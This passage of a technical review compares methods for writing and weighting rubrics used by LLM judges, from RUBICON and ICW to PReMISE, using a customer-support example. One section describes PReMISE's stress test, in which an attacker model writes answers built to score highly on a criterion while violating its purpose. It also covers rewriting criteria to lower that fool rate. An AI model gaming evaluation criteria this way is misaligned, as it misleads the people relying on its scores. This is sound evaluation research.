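Removing any one of Auto-Rubric's five dimensions lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 7.1 points, so none of them merely repeats the others. A team can test individual criteria the same way, removing one at a time and measuring accuracy again before removing another. If two criteria are exact duplicates, removing both could lower accuracy a lot even though removing either one alone may change nothing.

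### Seventy pairs against 26 million

The finished rubric improved average accuracy across four benchmarks for each of these seven judges:

| Judge | No rubric (%) | Rubric from 70 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.0 | 89.3 |

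Xie and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-8B with the rubric beat a reward model built on the same Qwen3-8B, which averaged 82.0% after training on 26 million preference pairs, about 370,000 times as many as were used to learn the rubric. But Qwen3-8B already scored 81.8% without a rubric, and the rubric added 2.8 points, so most of the judge's ability was in the model before it saw any preference pairs.

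A second reward model from the same family, also with 8 billion parameters but based on Llama 3.1, averaged 90.9%, higher than any judge with the rubric, including the far larger Qwen3-235B. The rubric also takes more compute to apply, because the judge voted five or ten times per comparison on three of the four benchmarks. Seventy pairs can evidently produce a useful rubric, but a team that mainly wants accuracy and has millions of labels may do better with a trained reward model.

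The source of the preferences made little difference. A rubric learned from GPT-4's ratings came within 1.2 points, on average, of one learned from human preferences for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude 4 Sonnet. This helps teams without human labels, but it also suggests that the criteria are fairly generic. They include factual accuracy, following the user's requirements and clear structure, which most people could have listed without seeing any data.

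### Letting the labels choose

Neither the coding rate nor a language model's rewriting uses the relation between a criterion's verdicts and the labels. RUBICON, Biyani and colleagues' system for conversations with a debugging assistant, uses that relation to choose its criteria. It follows SPUR's extraction step but adds new criteria to a growing pool instead of rewriting one short list after each batch. GPT-4 then deletes criteria that repeat the same idea. A judge rates each remaining criterion on a five-point scale, and the system converts the rating to a score from 0 to 10. Scores for signs of dissatisfaction count as negative.

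The system starts with an empty rubric and adds one criterion at a time until it has ten for satisfaction and ten for dissatisfaction. One measure it uses is separation, the difference between the average total scores of good and bad conversations:

$$L_C(R) = \underset{c \in C^+}{\text{mean}}\ \text{Score}(R, c) - \underset{c \in C^-}{\text{mean}}\ \text{Score}(R, c)$$

$C^+$ and $C^-$ are the good and bad training conversations. Because the total score is a sum, a rubric's separation is the sum of its criteria's separations, even when the criteria overlap. In the support example, with one point per criterion, A contributes 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 and B contributes 0.40. C ("invents a company policy") contributes 0.20 when the rubric subtracts a point for it. A duplicate of B contributes another 0.40. A system that chose the three criteria with the largest separations would take A, B and the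 duplicate, and leave out C. RUBICON limits satisfaction and dissatisfaction criteria separately, so it would keep C here, but duplicates could still displace other criteria of the same kind. Duplicates therefore need to be deleted beforehand, although none of Biyani and colleagues' comparisons measures how much this helps.

The other measure, sharpness, is how cleanly a threshold divides the two groups. For each possible threshold, the system calculates the share of good conversations and the share of bad conversations that the threshold would label correctly. Plotted against the threshold, these shares form two curves, and the system measures how far they are from an ideal S-shape that switches steeply at the midpoint between the groups. Biyani and colleagues call this error the sharpness loss, $L_S$, and combine it with the separation term, $L_C$, as $L_C + \alpha L_S$, where α is a positive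 weight chosen by cross-validation.

According to the paper's text, the system adds the criterion that minimises this sum, but the pseudocode picks the one that maximises it. Neither makes sense, because the sum combines separation, which should be large, with error, which should be small. Maximising $L_C - \alpha L_S$ would do what the paper describes, and the results suggest that the program did something similar. Compared with using separation alone, including sharpness lowered the separation slightly, from 29.7 to 27.4, and raised the share of conversations that the rubric could label with confidence from 74% to 84%.

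The threshold lies halfway between the average scores of the good and bad training conversations. If these were 30 and 4, the threshold would be 17. RUBICON can also leave a band around the threshold unlabelled. For example, if labels are at least 90% precise above 21 and below 12, a conversation that scores 15 gets no label, and someone can read it instead.

Biyani and colleagues used 50 conversations to build the rubric and 50 to test it. They compared RUBICON with SPUR and with the original Bing Copilot rubric. They also had an experienced software engineer adapt the Bing rubric by hand, replacing seven of its twenty criteria.

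| Rubric | Separation | Labelled at 90% precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot rubric | 11.0 | 58% | 70% |
| Bing rubric adapted by hand | 11.3 | 64% | 76% |
| SPUR, learned from debugging conversations | 3.0 | 28% | 58% |
| RUBICON | 27.4 | 84% | 76% |

RUBICON did far better than SPUR, but it got 38 of the 50 labels right, the same as the rubric an engineer had adapted by replacing seven criteria. With so few conversations, a rough 95% interval for that accuracy is 64% to 88%, which includes the unadapted Bing rubric's 70%. Choosing among many criteria with only 50 training conversations will also probably mean that some are selected by chance.

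The precision and recall figures imply that RUBICON mislabelled one of the 25 good conversations and 11 of the 25 bad ones. The hand-adapted rubric mislabelled three good conversations and nine bad ones, so it was slightly better at finding failures.

RUBICON's advantage is therefore mostly that it could label 84% of the test conversations with confidence, against 64% for the hand-adapted rubric. The 84% may be optimistic, because Biyani and colleagues appear to have set the edges of the uncertain band using the test conversations' labels, which a team wouldn't have for new conversations. The threshold behind the 76% accuracy came from the training conversations, so the 76% is a fairer guide to future performance.

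Much of RUBICON's success seems to come from its prompts. They describe what a debugging assistant should achieve, such as locating the bug, and include principles of good conversation based on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims: a speaker should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Biyani and colleagues removed each set of instructions in turn:

| Instructions in the prompts | Separation | Labelled at 90% precision | Accuracy |
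|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 27.4 | 84% | 76% |
| Without conversation principles | 23.7 | 72% | 64% |
| Without the debugging task | 17.9 | 66% | 52% |
| Without either | 15.7 | 62% | 50% |

Accuracy varied much less between different ways of selecting criteria from the same pool, from 72% to 76%, a difference of two conversations. But the last rubric was better than its fall to 50% suggests. It gave good conversations an average of 15.7 points more than bad ones, a larger gap than either version of the Bing rubric produced. It scored 50% because it labelled every test conversation good, so the threshold from the training conversations must have been too low. A team with a disappointing rubric should check the threshold before replacing the criteria.

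### Selection without human labels

Rubricon has a confusingly similar name but no connection with RUBICON. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, replace human labels with the assumption that a stronger language model usually writes better answers than a weaker one. For each task, the system collects five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge checks every criterion on all eight. The usefulness of a criterion $c$ is

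$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of strong answers} - \text{pass rate of weak answers}$$

If four of the five strong answers and one of the three weak ones satisfy a criterion, then $e = 0.80 - 0.33 = 0.47$. Shen and colleagues had already used this kind of comparison to remove criteria that favoured the weaker model.

Rubricon writes five draft rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average $e$. It then looks for gaps, for example by having one language model write deliberately bad answers that the rubric might miss and another list their faults without seeing the rubric. Finally, it drops criteria with $e$ below −0.10, along with any that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy.

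Tkachenko and colleagues tested each stage on four benchmarks that include expert-written rubrics. For every task, they ranked eight new answers by the generated rubric and by the expert one, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Stage | Correlation with expert ranking | Number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Best draft by $e$ | 0.364 | 20.6 |
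| Adding criteria from the other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Adding requirements from the task | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Adding faults found in bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Adding omissions found in good answers | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Dropping misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Choosing the best draft made almost no difference. Looking at bad answers gave the largest single gain, and dropping about four criteria per rubric then improved the correlation further, so a shorter list can be better as well as quicker to apply. After a second round of additions and removals, the correlation was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for Shen and colleagues' method.

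On a separate set of human preferences, Tkachenko and colleagues' rubrics agreed with people 59.8% of the time and Shen and colleagues' 58.7%. Each figure has a standard error of almost two points, so the difference is too small to show which method is better. Both methods also received human experts' reasoning on one of the four benchmarks and experts' answers on another.

The support company could use this approach before it had any customer ratings, by comparing a strong chatbot's replies with a weak one's. The system would probably keep "gives concrete steps". If both chatbots invented policies equally often, $e$ for "invents no company policy" would be zero, and the system could keep that criterion too because zero is above the cut-off. But if the weaker chatbot wrote shorter replies, the system would drop "is brief", even if customers preferred short replies.

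## How much each criterion should count

A criterion's weight can express how much it matters, how well it predicts the label, or how reliably the judge can tell whether it is met. Only people can decide how much a criterion matters. Labelled conversations show how well it predicts the label, and comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones shows how reliable the judge is.

A criterion's importance can conflict with how well it predicts the labels and how reliably the judge can check it. Suppose the support chatbot revealed another customer's home address in two of the 200 conversations, which is probably the worst thing it did. One customer was alarmed and clicked thumbs-down. The other got a helpful answer to her own question and clicked thumbs-up. The fault is equally common in good and bad conversations, so as a predictor it deserves a weight of zero. The judge can't detect it reliably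 either, because it would need the company's records to know whose address it is.

No single number can express all of this, and enough minor virtues can offset even a large penalty in a sum. The company would do better to leave such a fault out of the sum and have a person review every suspected case, whatever the total score.

The chemistry exams that Rao and Callison-Burch used contain a milder conflict. In a question about the law of multiple proportions, students earned two points for explaining that whole-number ratios mean matter comes in indivisible units, while most other criteria were worth one. In one run, the judge agreed with the human graders on this criterion for only 17 of 29 answers (κ = 0.03), which is hardly better than chance. Halving the criterion's weight would make the totals less erratic, but they would no longer be the marks the examiners intended. A clearer criterion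 or a human grader would be a better remedy.

### Log-odds weights

The simplest way to get predictive weights is to compare how often each criterion holds in the two groups. Suppose a criterion holds in a share $p$ of good conversations and a share $q$ of bad ones. Finding that it holds multiplies the odds that a conversation is good by $p/q$, and finding that it doesn't hold multiplies them by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, and the weight is the difference between the two logarithms:

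$$w = \ln\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{1-p}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

For the three criteria in the support example, this gives

$$w_A = \ln\frac{0.80 \times 0.70}{0.30 \times 0.20} = 2.23, \qquad w_B = \ln\frac{0.70 \times 0.70}{0.30 \times 0.30} = 1.69, \qquad w_C = \ln\frac{0.05 \times 0.75}{0.25 \times 0.95} = -1.85$$

When none of the criteria holds, the log-odds that a conversation is good are −1.86. A conversation therefore counts as good if the weights of the criteria that hold for it add up to more than 1.86.

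| What the judge finds | Total | Estimated chance that it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Solution and steps (A, B) | 3.93 | 89% |
| Solution only (A) | 2.23 | 59% |
| Solution, steps and an invented policy (A, B, C) | 2.08 | 55% |
| Steps only (B) | 1.69 | 46% |
| Solution and an invented policy (A, C) | 0.39 | 19% |
| None of the three | 0 | 13% |

Adding the weights is correct only if the criteria are independent within each group. Among good conversations, the chatbot must be equally likely to have given concrete steps whether or not it solved the problem, and the same must be true among bad ones. On that assumption, the weighted rubric should label about 154 of the 200 conversations correctly, compared with 150 for A alone.

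A duplicate criterion violates the assumption completely. If the rubric also contains "tells the customer what to do next", and its verdicts always match B's, steps count for 3.39 in total, more than the 2.23 for a solution. The threshold rises to 2.71, so the rubric now labels conversations with steps but no solution as good and those with a solution but no steps as bad. The expected number of correct labels falls to about 145, fewer than with A alone.

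Log-odds weights already account for the judge's reliability, because mistakes make its verdicts less predictive. If a worse judge were wrong about A in one conversation out of five, A would appear to hold in 68% of good conversations and 38% of bad ones, and its weight would fall from 2.23 to 1.24. A team that fitted weights to this judge's verdicts and then lowered them again for unreliability would count the same mistakes twice.

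### Fitting all the weights together

Logistic regression estimates all the weights at once, so each weight reflects what a criterion adds when the others are already known. With $v_k$ equal to 1 if criterion $k$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, the model is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} = b + \sum_k w_k v_k$$

A computer searches for the constant $b$ and the weights that make the observed labels most probable. If the criteria are independent within each group, these weights will be close to the log-odds weights.

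The search can go wrong with few labels. If a fault occurs in two bad conversations and no good ones, the best-fitting weight is minus infinity. Statisticians therefore add a penalty for large weights and minimise

$$-\sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid v_i) + \lambda \sum_k w_k^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of conversation $i$. A larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. The usual way to choose λ is cross-validation, which means fitting the weights on part of the training data, checking them on the rest and repeating this with different parts.

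The penalty also spreads weight across duplicate criteria. If two criteria always get the same verdict, only the sum of their weights affects the predictions. The squared weights add up to about 2.9 if one criterion gets 1.69 and the other gets zero, but only about 1.4 if each gets 0.85, so the regression chooses the even split. Together the two then count about as much as B did alone. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, known as the lasso, tends to keep one criterion from a correlated group and set the others to zero. This makes the rubric shorter, but chance variation in the data can determine which criterion remains.

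Correlated criteria can also end up with a sign that looks wrong. Suppose the chatbot uses a numbered list in 48 good conversations and 30 bad ones. Its log-odds weight is 0.77, so on its own a numbered list is a good sign. But lists mostly occur where there are concrete steps:

| | Good, with a list | Good, without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with concrete steps | 45 of 67 (67%) | 25 of 33 (76%) |
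| Conversations without concrete steps | 3 of 11 (27%) | 27 of 89 (30%) |

In both rows, conversations with a list did slightly worse, so a regression that includes both criteria would give lists a weight of about −0.3. The margin of error is about ±0.8, so the negative weight could easily be due to chance, though customers may prefer steps in plain paragraphs. This evidence is too weak for the company to tell its developers to remove numbered lists.

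One safeguard is to word every criterion as a strength and forbid negative weights. A criterion that would have received a negative weight then usually gets zero. This keeps the rubric easy to explain, but it would also hide a supposed strength that is actually a weakness.

A regression needs many labels to estimate the weights precisely. With 100 conversations in each group, the 95% interval for A's log-odds weight is roughly 1.6 to 2.9, and for B's it is 1.1 to 2.3, so 200 labels are hardly enough to show that A deserves more weight than B. The interval for C is wider, from −2.9 to −0.8, because only 30 conversations contain an invented policy. An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten examples of the rarer label per criterion, which would allow ten criteria here. Statisticians have criticised that rule as too crude, and rare criteria need more examples.

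### The case for equal weights

Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that fitted weights are often unnecessary. An "improper" model is one whose weights are not chosen to fit the data as closely as possible. One of his examples was predicting professors' later ratings of doctoral students from the students' test scores, earlier grades and college selectivity. Adding the three with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48 with the ratings, while regression weights gave 0.38 on students outside the sample used to fit them.

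Equal weights work because the exact weights often make little difference. If each predictor points in the right direction and the predictors tend to be positively correlated, most reasonable weightings rank people in a similar order. A regression also fits noise in a small sample, which equal weights avoid because they aren't estimated from the data. In the support example, adding one point each for A and B and subtracting one for C should get about 152 of the 200 labels right if the criteria are independent, two fewer than the log-odds weights.

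The argument for equal weights assumes that someone has chosen relevant predictors, knows whether each should count for or against, and has put them on a common scale. Regression can predict better when there are many examples or when some predictors are much better than others. In another of Dawes's data sets, with more than 800 psychiatric patients and 11 test scores, regression weights reached a correlation of 0.46 and equal weights 0.34.

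Dawes's predictors were few and sensibly chosen, which isn't always true of criteria written by a language model. Yang and colleagues give the example of two answers to a question about the capital of France. One correctly says Paris, while the other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores higher because it meets two trivial criteria and fails only the important one.

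Equal weights also count overlapping criteria more than once. Shen and colleagues correct for this without using any labels. They estimate from the judge's verdicts how the criteria vary together, and collect these variances and covariances in a matrix $\Sigma$. The weights are

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. This amounts to transforming the verdicts until they are uncorrelated and then weighting the transformed verdicts equally.

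If two criteria have a correlation of 0.9, a third is unrelated to both, and all three vary equally, their weights are in the ratio 0.73 to 0.73 to 1. Together, the two overlapping criteria count 1.45 times as much as the third, so the correction removes only a little more than half of the double counting, and merging duplicates beforehand is still worthwhile. Applied as written, the formula also gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts rarely vary. A criterion that holds in one answer out of a hundred gets five times the weight of one that holds in half of them, regardless of whether it concerns something serious, such as a leaked address, or something minor, such as a spelling mistake.

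Shen and colleagues recommend this method for open-ended tasks, where no single criterion dominates. They also tried asking a language model to assign the weights. With GPT-4o as the judge, these weights reached 72.4% on JudgeBench and 72.6% on the larger collection of human preferences, about one point below the correlation-aware weights on each. They still achieved more than half of the correlation-aware weights' improvement over equal weights.

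### Asking experts or a model what matters

Experts can set weights without any labelled examples. Rao and Callison-Burch used ResearcherBench, a test of AI research assistants that has 931 criteria for 65 questions. AI researchers classed 14% of the criteria as core findings, worth three points each, 51% as supporting points, worth two, and 35% as useful details, worth one. This scale changes the result much less than its labels suggest, because the core findings make up only about 23% of the total weight.

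Language models can estimate importance with fewer resources, but asking them for numbers directly doesn't work very well. Yang and colleagues proposed Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW) in October 2026. A language model compares two criteria at a time and picks the one that is more important for the user's request. It makes each comparison in both orders, and a preference counts only if both answers agree. The system then records a fixed ratio such as 2 in a table if the first criterion is more important, ½ if it is less important, and 1 otherwise.

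Suppose a model considers "invents no company policy" more important than solving the problem, and solving the problem more important than giving steps. With a ratio of 2, the table is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & 1 & 2 \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \tfrac{1}{2} & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with the criteria in that order. ICW takes the weights from the table's principal eigenvector, the set of weights whose ratios best match the comparisons as a whole. Here they are 49%, 31% and 20%. The log-odds weights instead put solving the problem first, because they measure what predicts the customers' clicks.

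The comparisons can contradict each other, for example if the model ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. ICW measures how far the table is from fitting any set of weights. If the fit is poor, the model is shown its earlier answers and reasons and repeats the comparisons. The system keeps the new table only if it is more consistent.

Yang and colleagues compared several methods on six benchmarks, using the same criteria and the same verdicts throughout:

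| Source of the weights | Average accuracy, six benchmarks (%) | JudgeBench (%) | Precise-IF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 73.0 | 76.2 | 72.0 |
| Model assigns numbers directly | 73.2 | 77.0 | 72.3 |
| Model assigns coarse importance levels | 74.5 | 76.3 | 74.6 |
| Correlation-aware weights | 74.7 | 77.2 | 74.4 |
| ICW | 75.7 | 78.3 | 76.2 |

ICW did best on every benchmark. The largest gain was on Precise-IF, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions. The gain there was 4.2 percentage points; the 5.79% that Yang and colleagues report is the relative improvement. They chose the ratio and the consistency limit separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the results. That can't explain all of ICW's advantage, however, because every ratio of 2 or more that they tried beat the correlation-aware weights on average over four of the benchmarks.

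When the model compared all pairs in a single call instead of separately, accuracy on JudgeBench dropped to 75.8%, slightly below equal weights. Separate comparisons take many calls if every prompt has its own rubric, since 20 criteria require 380 calls per round. A company with one rubric for all its conversations would need to set the weights only once, but the experiments don't cover that situation because ICW set new weights for each prompt. A general-purpose model may also not know which faults matter most in a specialised field, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge for healthcare.

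These weights stay the same for every answer to a given prompt, unlike SPUR's impact scores, which the judge assigns anew for each conversation.

### Weighting by the judge's certainty

A judge's yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the decision was. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate this by asking the judge about the same criterion with six differently worded prompts. If all six answers are yes, the judge is presumably certain. If only four are yes, the verdict is still yes but deserves less trust.

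To convert this agreement into a weight, Pan and colleagues use conformal calibration, which compares a new verdict with past verdicts whose correct answers are known. They take about 2,000 annotated verdicts and measure how far the share of yes answers was from the correct answer, 0 or 1. For a new verdict at distance $s$ from its own majority answer, the weight before normalisation is

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of calibration verdicts with distance} \ge s}{1 + \text{number of calibration verdicts}}$$

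A unanimous verdict has a distance of 0 and gets a weight of 1. A four-to-two verdict has a distance of ⅓. If 400 of 2,000 calibration verdicts were at least that far from the correct answer, the four-to-two verdict gets a weight of 401/2,001, or about 0.20.

The method guarantees that, if new verdicts resemble the calibration data, the chance that a verdict is both correct and given a weight of 0.1 or less is at most 10%. The same holds for any other cut-off, such as at most 20% for a weight of 0.2 or less. The method does not guarantee that wrong verdicts get low weights. If a judge misunderstands a criterion in the same way under all six wordings, its wrong verdict gets full weight.

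Across five benchmarks and three judges, these weights beat equal weights in all 15 comparisons, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points (4.7 on average). Taking a majority vote over the six wordings while keeping equal weights gained only 1.2 points on average, so most of the benefit came from the weights. This is a large improvement for a method that changes neither the criteria nor the judge, but it needs six calls per criterion instead of one, which means 3,600 calls instead of 600 for the 200 support conversations.

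On RubricBench, the choice of criteria affected accuracy many times more than the weights did, as Dawes would have expected. With equal weights, accuracy was 78.0% to 80.3% for human-checked rubrics and 50.1% to 55.8% for rubrics written by a language model. Certainty weights raised accuracy with the model-written rubrics only to between 51.5% and 56.9%.

The judge's certainty is also a poor measure of a criterion's importance. If its verdict on whether the chatbot leaked an address varies between wordings, this method gives that verdict less weight, even though someone should investigate the possible leak. The variation would be more useful as a reason to pass the conversation to a person.

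### How well fitted weights work

The chemistry exams are close to an ideal case for fitting weights. The published data contain each student's score and the graders' verdict on every criterion, but not how many points each criterion was worth. Rao and Callison-Burch recovered the points by least squares, choosing the weights that minimised the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. For three of the four questions, the weights were close to 1 or 2 and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores.

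For the remaining question, they explained only 54.2%, yet the weights were still 1.00 or 2.00 and added up to the maximum score of 9. The fit was poor partly because graders gave 13 students full marks without ticking any criteria. The equation has no constant term, so answers with no ticked criteria can't influence the weights and only worsen the fit. A poor fit therefore doesn't always mean that the weights are wrong.

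Recovering the weights worked so well because the examiners had added up points, and there were about 300 answers per question for six to eight criteria. Customers don't add up points before they click a button, so there may be no correct set of weights to recover.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, tested fitted weights on less orderly labels. They collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources and had 21 judges compare each pair on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail, and also choose an overall winner. Judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure overstates their agreement because it leaves out comparisons where a judge changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better, but all 19 found the same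 plan more specific. The agreement on attributes suggests that part of the judges' disagreement over winners is about how much each attribute should count.

For each source, Cao and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression that predicted the source's labels from a judge's attribute comparisons. Average accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% using each judge's own overall choice to 72.0% using the regression, and all 21 judges improved. This gain doesn't show how much better fitted weights are than equal ones, because the baseline didn't use equal weights.

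They also compared fitting weights with writing the criteria into the judge's prompt, and with fine-tuning, which adjusts the judge's internal parameters to match the labels:

| Accuracy on held-out pairs (%) | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own choice | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Six criteria in the prompt | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
| The same six with fitted weights | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |
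| 87 fitted weights, 32 labels per source | 66.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| 87 fitted weights, 256 labels per source | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| 87 fitted weights, all training labels | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per source | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Fine-tuning, all training labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |

Fitting weights for six criteria beat listing the criteria in the prompt by 1.75 to 2.80 points for three judges and was 0.07 points worse for the fourth. The six criteria also achieved at least 70% of the gain from using all 87. But they were chosen because they had the largest weights in a regression on all the training labels, about 2,000 per source, so a team with few labels could not have identified them as reliably. The method also takes more calls, because the judge compares outputs on each criterion separately and in both orders.

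With 32 labels per source, two of the four judges did worse than with no adjustment. With 128 or more, all four did better. In a separate test with nine judges and three sources, the gains levelled off between 128 and 256 labels. The four judges in the table still gained 0.8 to 1.9 points from using all the labels, but with that many, fine-tuning was better for three of them.

The weights don't transfer well between sources. Longer answers were more likely to be preferred in one collection and less likely in another. A company that used weights learned from someone else's data could reward the opposite of what its own customers like.

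Guo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *SurveyLens*, provide the comparison with equal weights that JudgeProfile lacks. They evaluated AI systems that write surveys of scientific literature, using a rubric for each academic discipline. To fit the weights, they used preference pairs and a version of logistic regression called the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two surveys' scores predicts which one is better:

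$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^\top (x_i - x_j)}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the two surveys' scores on the criteria. Guo and colleagues added a penalty on squared weights and did not allow negative weights.

Seven computer science researchers had compared the systems' outlines. Equal weights put 80.2% of the pairs in the same order as the researchers did, and fitted weights 81.0%. Replacing general criteria with the discipline's rubric had already raised agreement from 77.3% to 80.2%, so writing better criteria helped more than fitting the weights. The outline rubric covers only three aspects, which leaves little for weights to change. The weights were also fitted to Gemini-3-Pro's preferences, so the test doesn't show how much fitting them to the researchers' own preferences would have helped.

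### When fitting is worth its cost

Fitting the weights takes a computer less than a second, but collecting the labels and verdicts is expensive. A rubric with 20 criteria needs 4,000 verdicts on the 200 support conversations, and a fair test needs labels that weren't used for fitting.

A fair test needs many more labels than most teams expect. If two versions of a rubric disagree on one conversation in ten, it takes about 1,000 held-out conversations to tell a two-point difference in accuracy from chance. With 50, the company could not tell whether fitting had helped.

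With fewer than about 100 labels, equal weights are probably better, provided that the company has merged duplicate criteria and checked the direction of each one. Adding two or three levels of importance takes little effort and gained 1.5 points on average in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Fitting the weights becomes more attractive with several hundred labels, especially if some criteria predict much better than others.

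The company's purpose matters as much as the number of labels. Fitted weights suit a company that wants to estimate how many customers were satisfied last week. If the company wants to train or correct its chatbot, it should decide for itself how bad an invented policy is, because customers who believe the policy will click thumbs-up.

A company that already has equal or expert weights can also use them as the starting point for a regression. It replaces the usual penalty with

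$$\lambda \sum_k (w_k - w_k^{0})^2$$

where $w_k^{0}$ is the starting weight of criterion $k$ on the regression's scale. With few labels the weights stay close to where they started, and as more labels come in, the data can move them further.

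## Applying the rubric to new conversations

A rubric's scores depend on the judge that applies it, because two judges may interpret the same criterion differently. Suppose the support company switches to a newer judge model that is stricter about what counts as a concrete step. The new judge might mark criterion B as met in 40% of conversations instead of 50%, even though the chatbot hasn't changed, and the old weights and threshold would no longer fit.

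For this reason *PReMISE*, by a team at Amazon, treats the rubric and the judge together as one measuring instrument:

$$M_{J,r}(p, x) = J(p, x; r)$$

The measurement $M$ of an answer $x$ to a prompt $p$ depends on the judge $J$ as well as on the rubric text $r$, and changing either one produces a different measure. The team had three judges use rubrics from several methods to predict which of two answers people had preferred. For each of four collections, the rubrics came from 1,000 preference pairs and the test used 3,000 others. The averages include these:

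| Accuracy on held-out pairs (%) | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 67.8 | 70.3 | 66.4 |
| The team's rubric, first version | 65.2 | 67.9 | 63.6 |
| The team's rubric, edited | 68.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 |
| Auto-Rubric | 68.1 | 70.3 | 66.4 |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 67.4 | 69.9 | 67.0 |

The edited rubric's accuracy varied by 4.7 points between judges, but with any one judge it was within 1.2 points of the other two methods' rubrics. It did best of all with DeepSeek-V3, but with Qwen3-32B it did worse than using no rubric, so a team that changes its judge should test the rubric again.

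### Testing and editing a rubric

*PReMISE* tests four properties of a rubric, including whether its criteria are well formed, how reliable it is, and how well it fits people's preferences. Three models vote on whether each criterion is well formed, for example whether it covers a single behaviour. A rubric is reliable if different judges agree, one judge gives the same answer when it repeats the task, and paraphrasing a criterion doesn't change the scores. Preference fit is how well the rubric accounts for people's choices.

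The last property is resistance to cheating. For each criterion, an attacker model writes 500 answers meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. The judge scores them from 0 to 10, and another model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether the high-scoring answers are genuine. The fool rate is the share of the attacker's answers that score at least 7 and that the other model confirms as cheating.

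No method did best on every measure. Auto-Rubric had the lowest fool rate among the existing methods, at 30%, but its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts in the collection where the team measured this, so an attacker would rarely have criteria to exploit. Judges also agreed least about its criteria, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32. The highest agreement for any method was 0.58, below the 0.67 that researchers usually require to treat labels as reliable.

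In one of two separate edits to its own rubric, the team dropped criteria that did not favour the preferred answer often enough. This raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% across three judges and two prompt formats. But the judges did just as well with no rubric, so the edit only stopped the rubric from misleading them. They averaged 68.7% without a rubric and 68.5% with the edited one, excluding one combination of judge and prompt format in which DeepSeek-V3 often failed to give a usable answer.

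The other kind of edit rewrites criteria that the attacker can exploit. A language model may add a condition for when the criterion applies, list things that earn no credit, or cap the score. For example, it could add "steps for a different product earn no credit" to the criterion "gives concrete steps". The team kept a rewrite only if it lowered the fool rate on separate data without making the judges less reliable. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement between judges hardly changed. These rates are approximate, because human annotators confirmed only 16 of 22 answers that the checking model had called cheating.

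### One call or several

A judge can check all the criteria in one call or each in a separate call. Separate calls prevent the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, but the evidence on whether they improve accuracy is mixed.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five grading methods for RAND, an American research organisation. The simplest gives the judge the complete scoring guide in one call and asks for a score. The alternatives were to ask about each required item separately, to have a language model split the guide into weighted criteria, to have one rewrite the guide in more detail, and to let a program search for a better prompt. This table shows the average distance from the experts' scores, as a percentage of the scale, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

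| Method | Student essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call with the whole guide | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| One call per item | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Guide split into weighted criteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Guide rewritten in more detail | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Prompt found by a program | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single call was best or nearly best on all four tasks. Dev and colleagues emphasise that it reduced errors by 9 to 25 points, but that comparison was with weaker judge models using the same single-call method, so it shows the benefit of a better judge. The table does compare methods, but it is a little unfair to the weighted criteria and the automatic prompt search, because both were tuned on artificial examples. The experts had also scored the essays as a whole, so a judge that does the same has an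 advantage in reproducing their scores.

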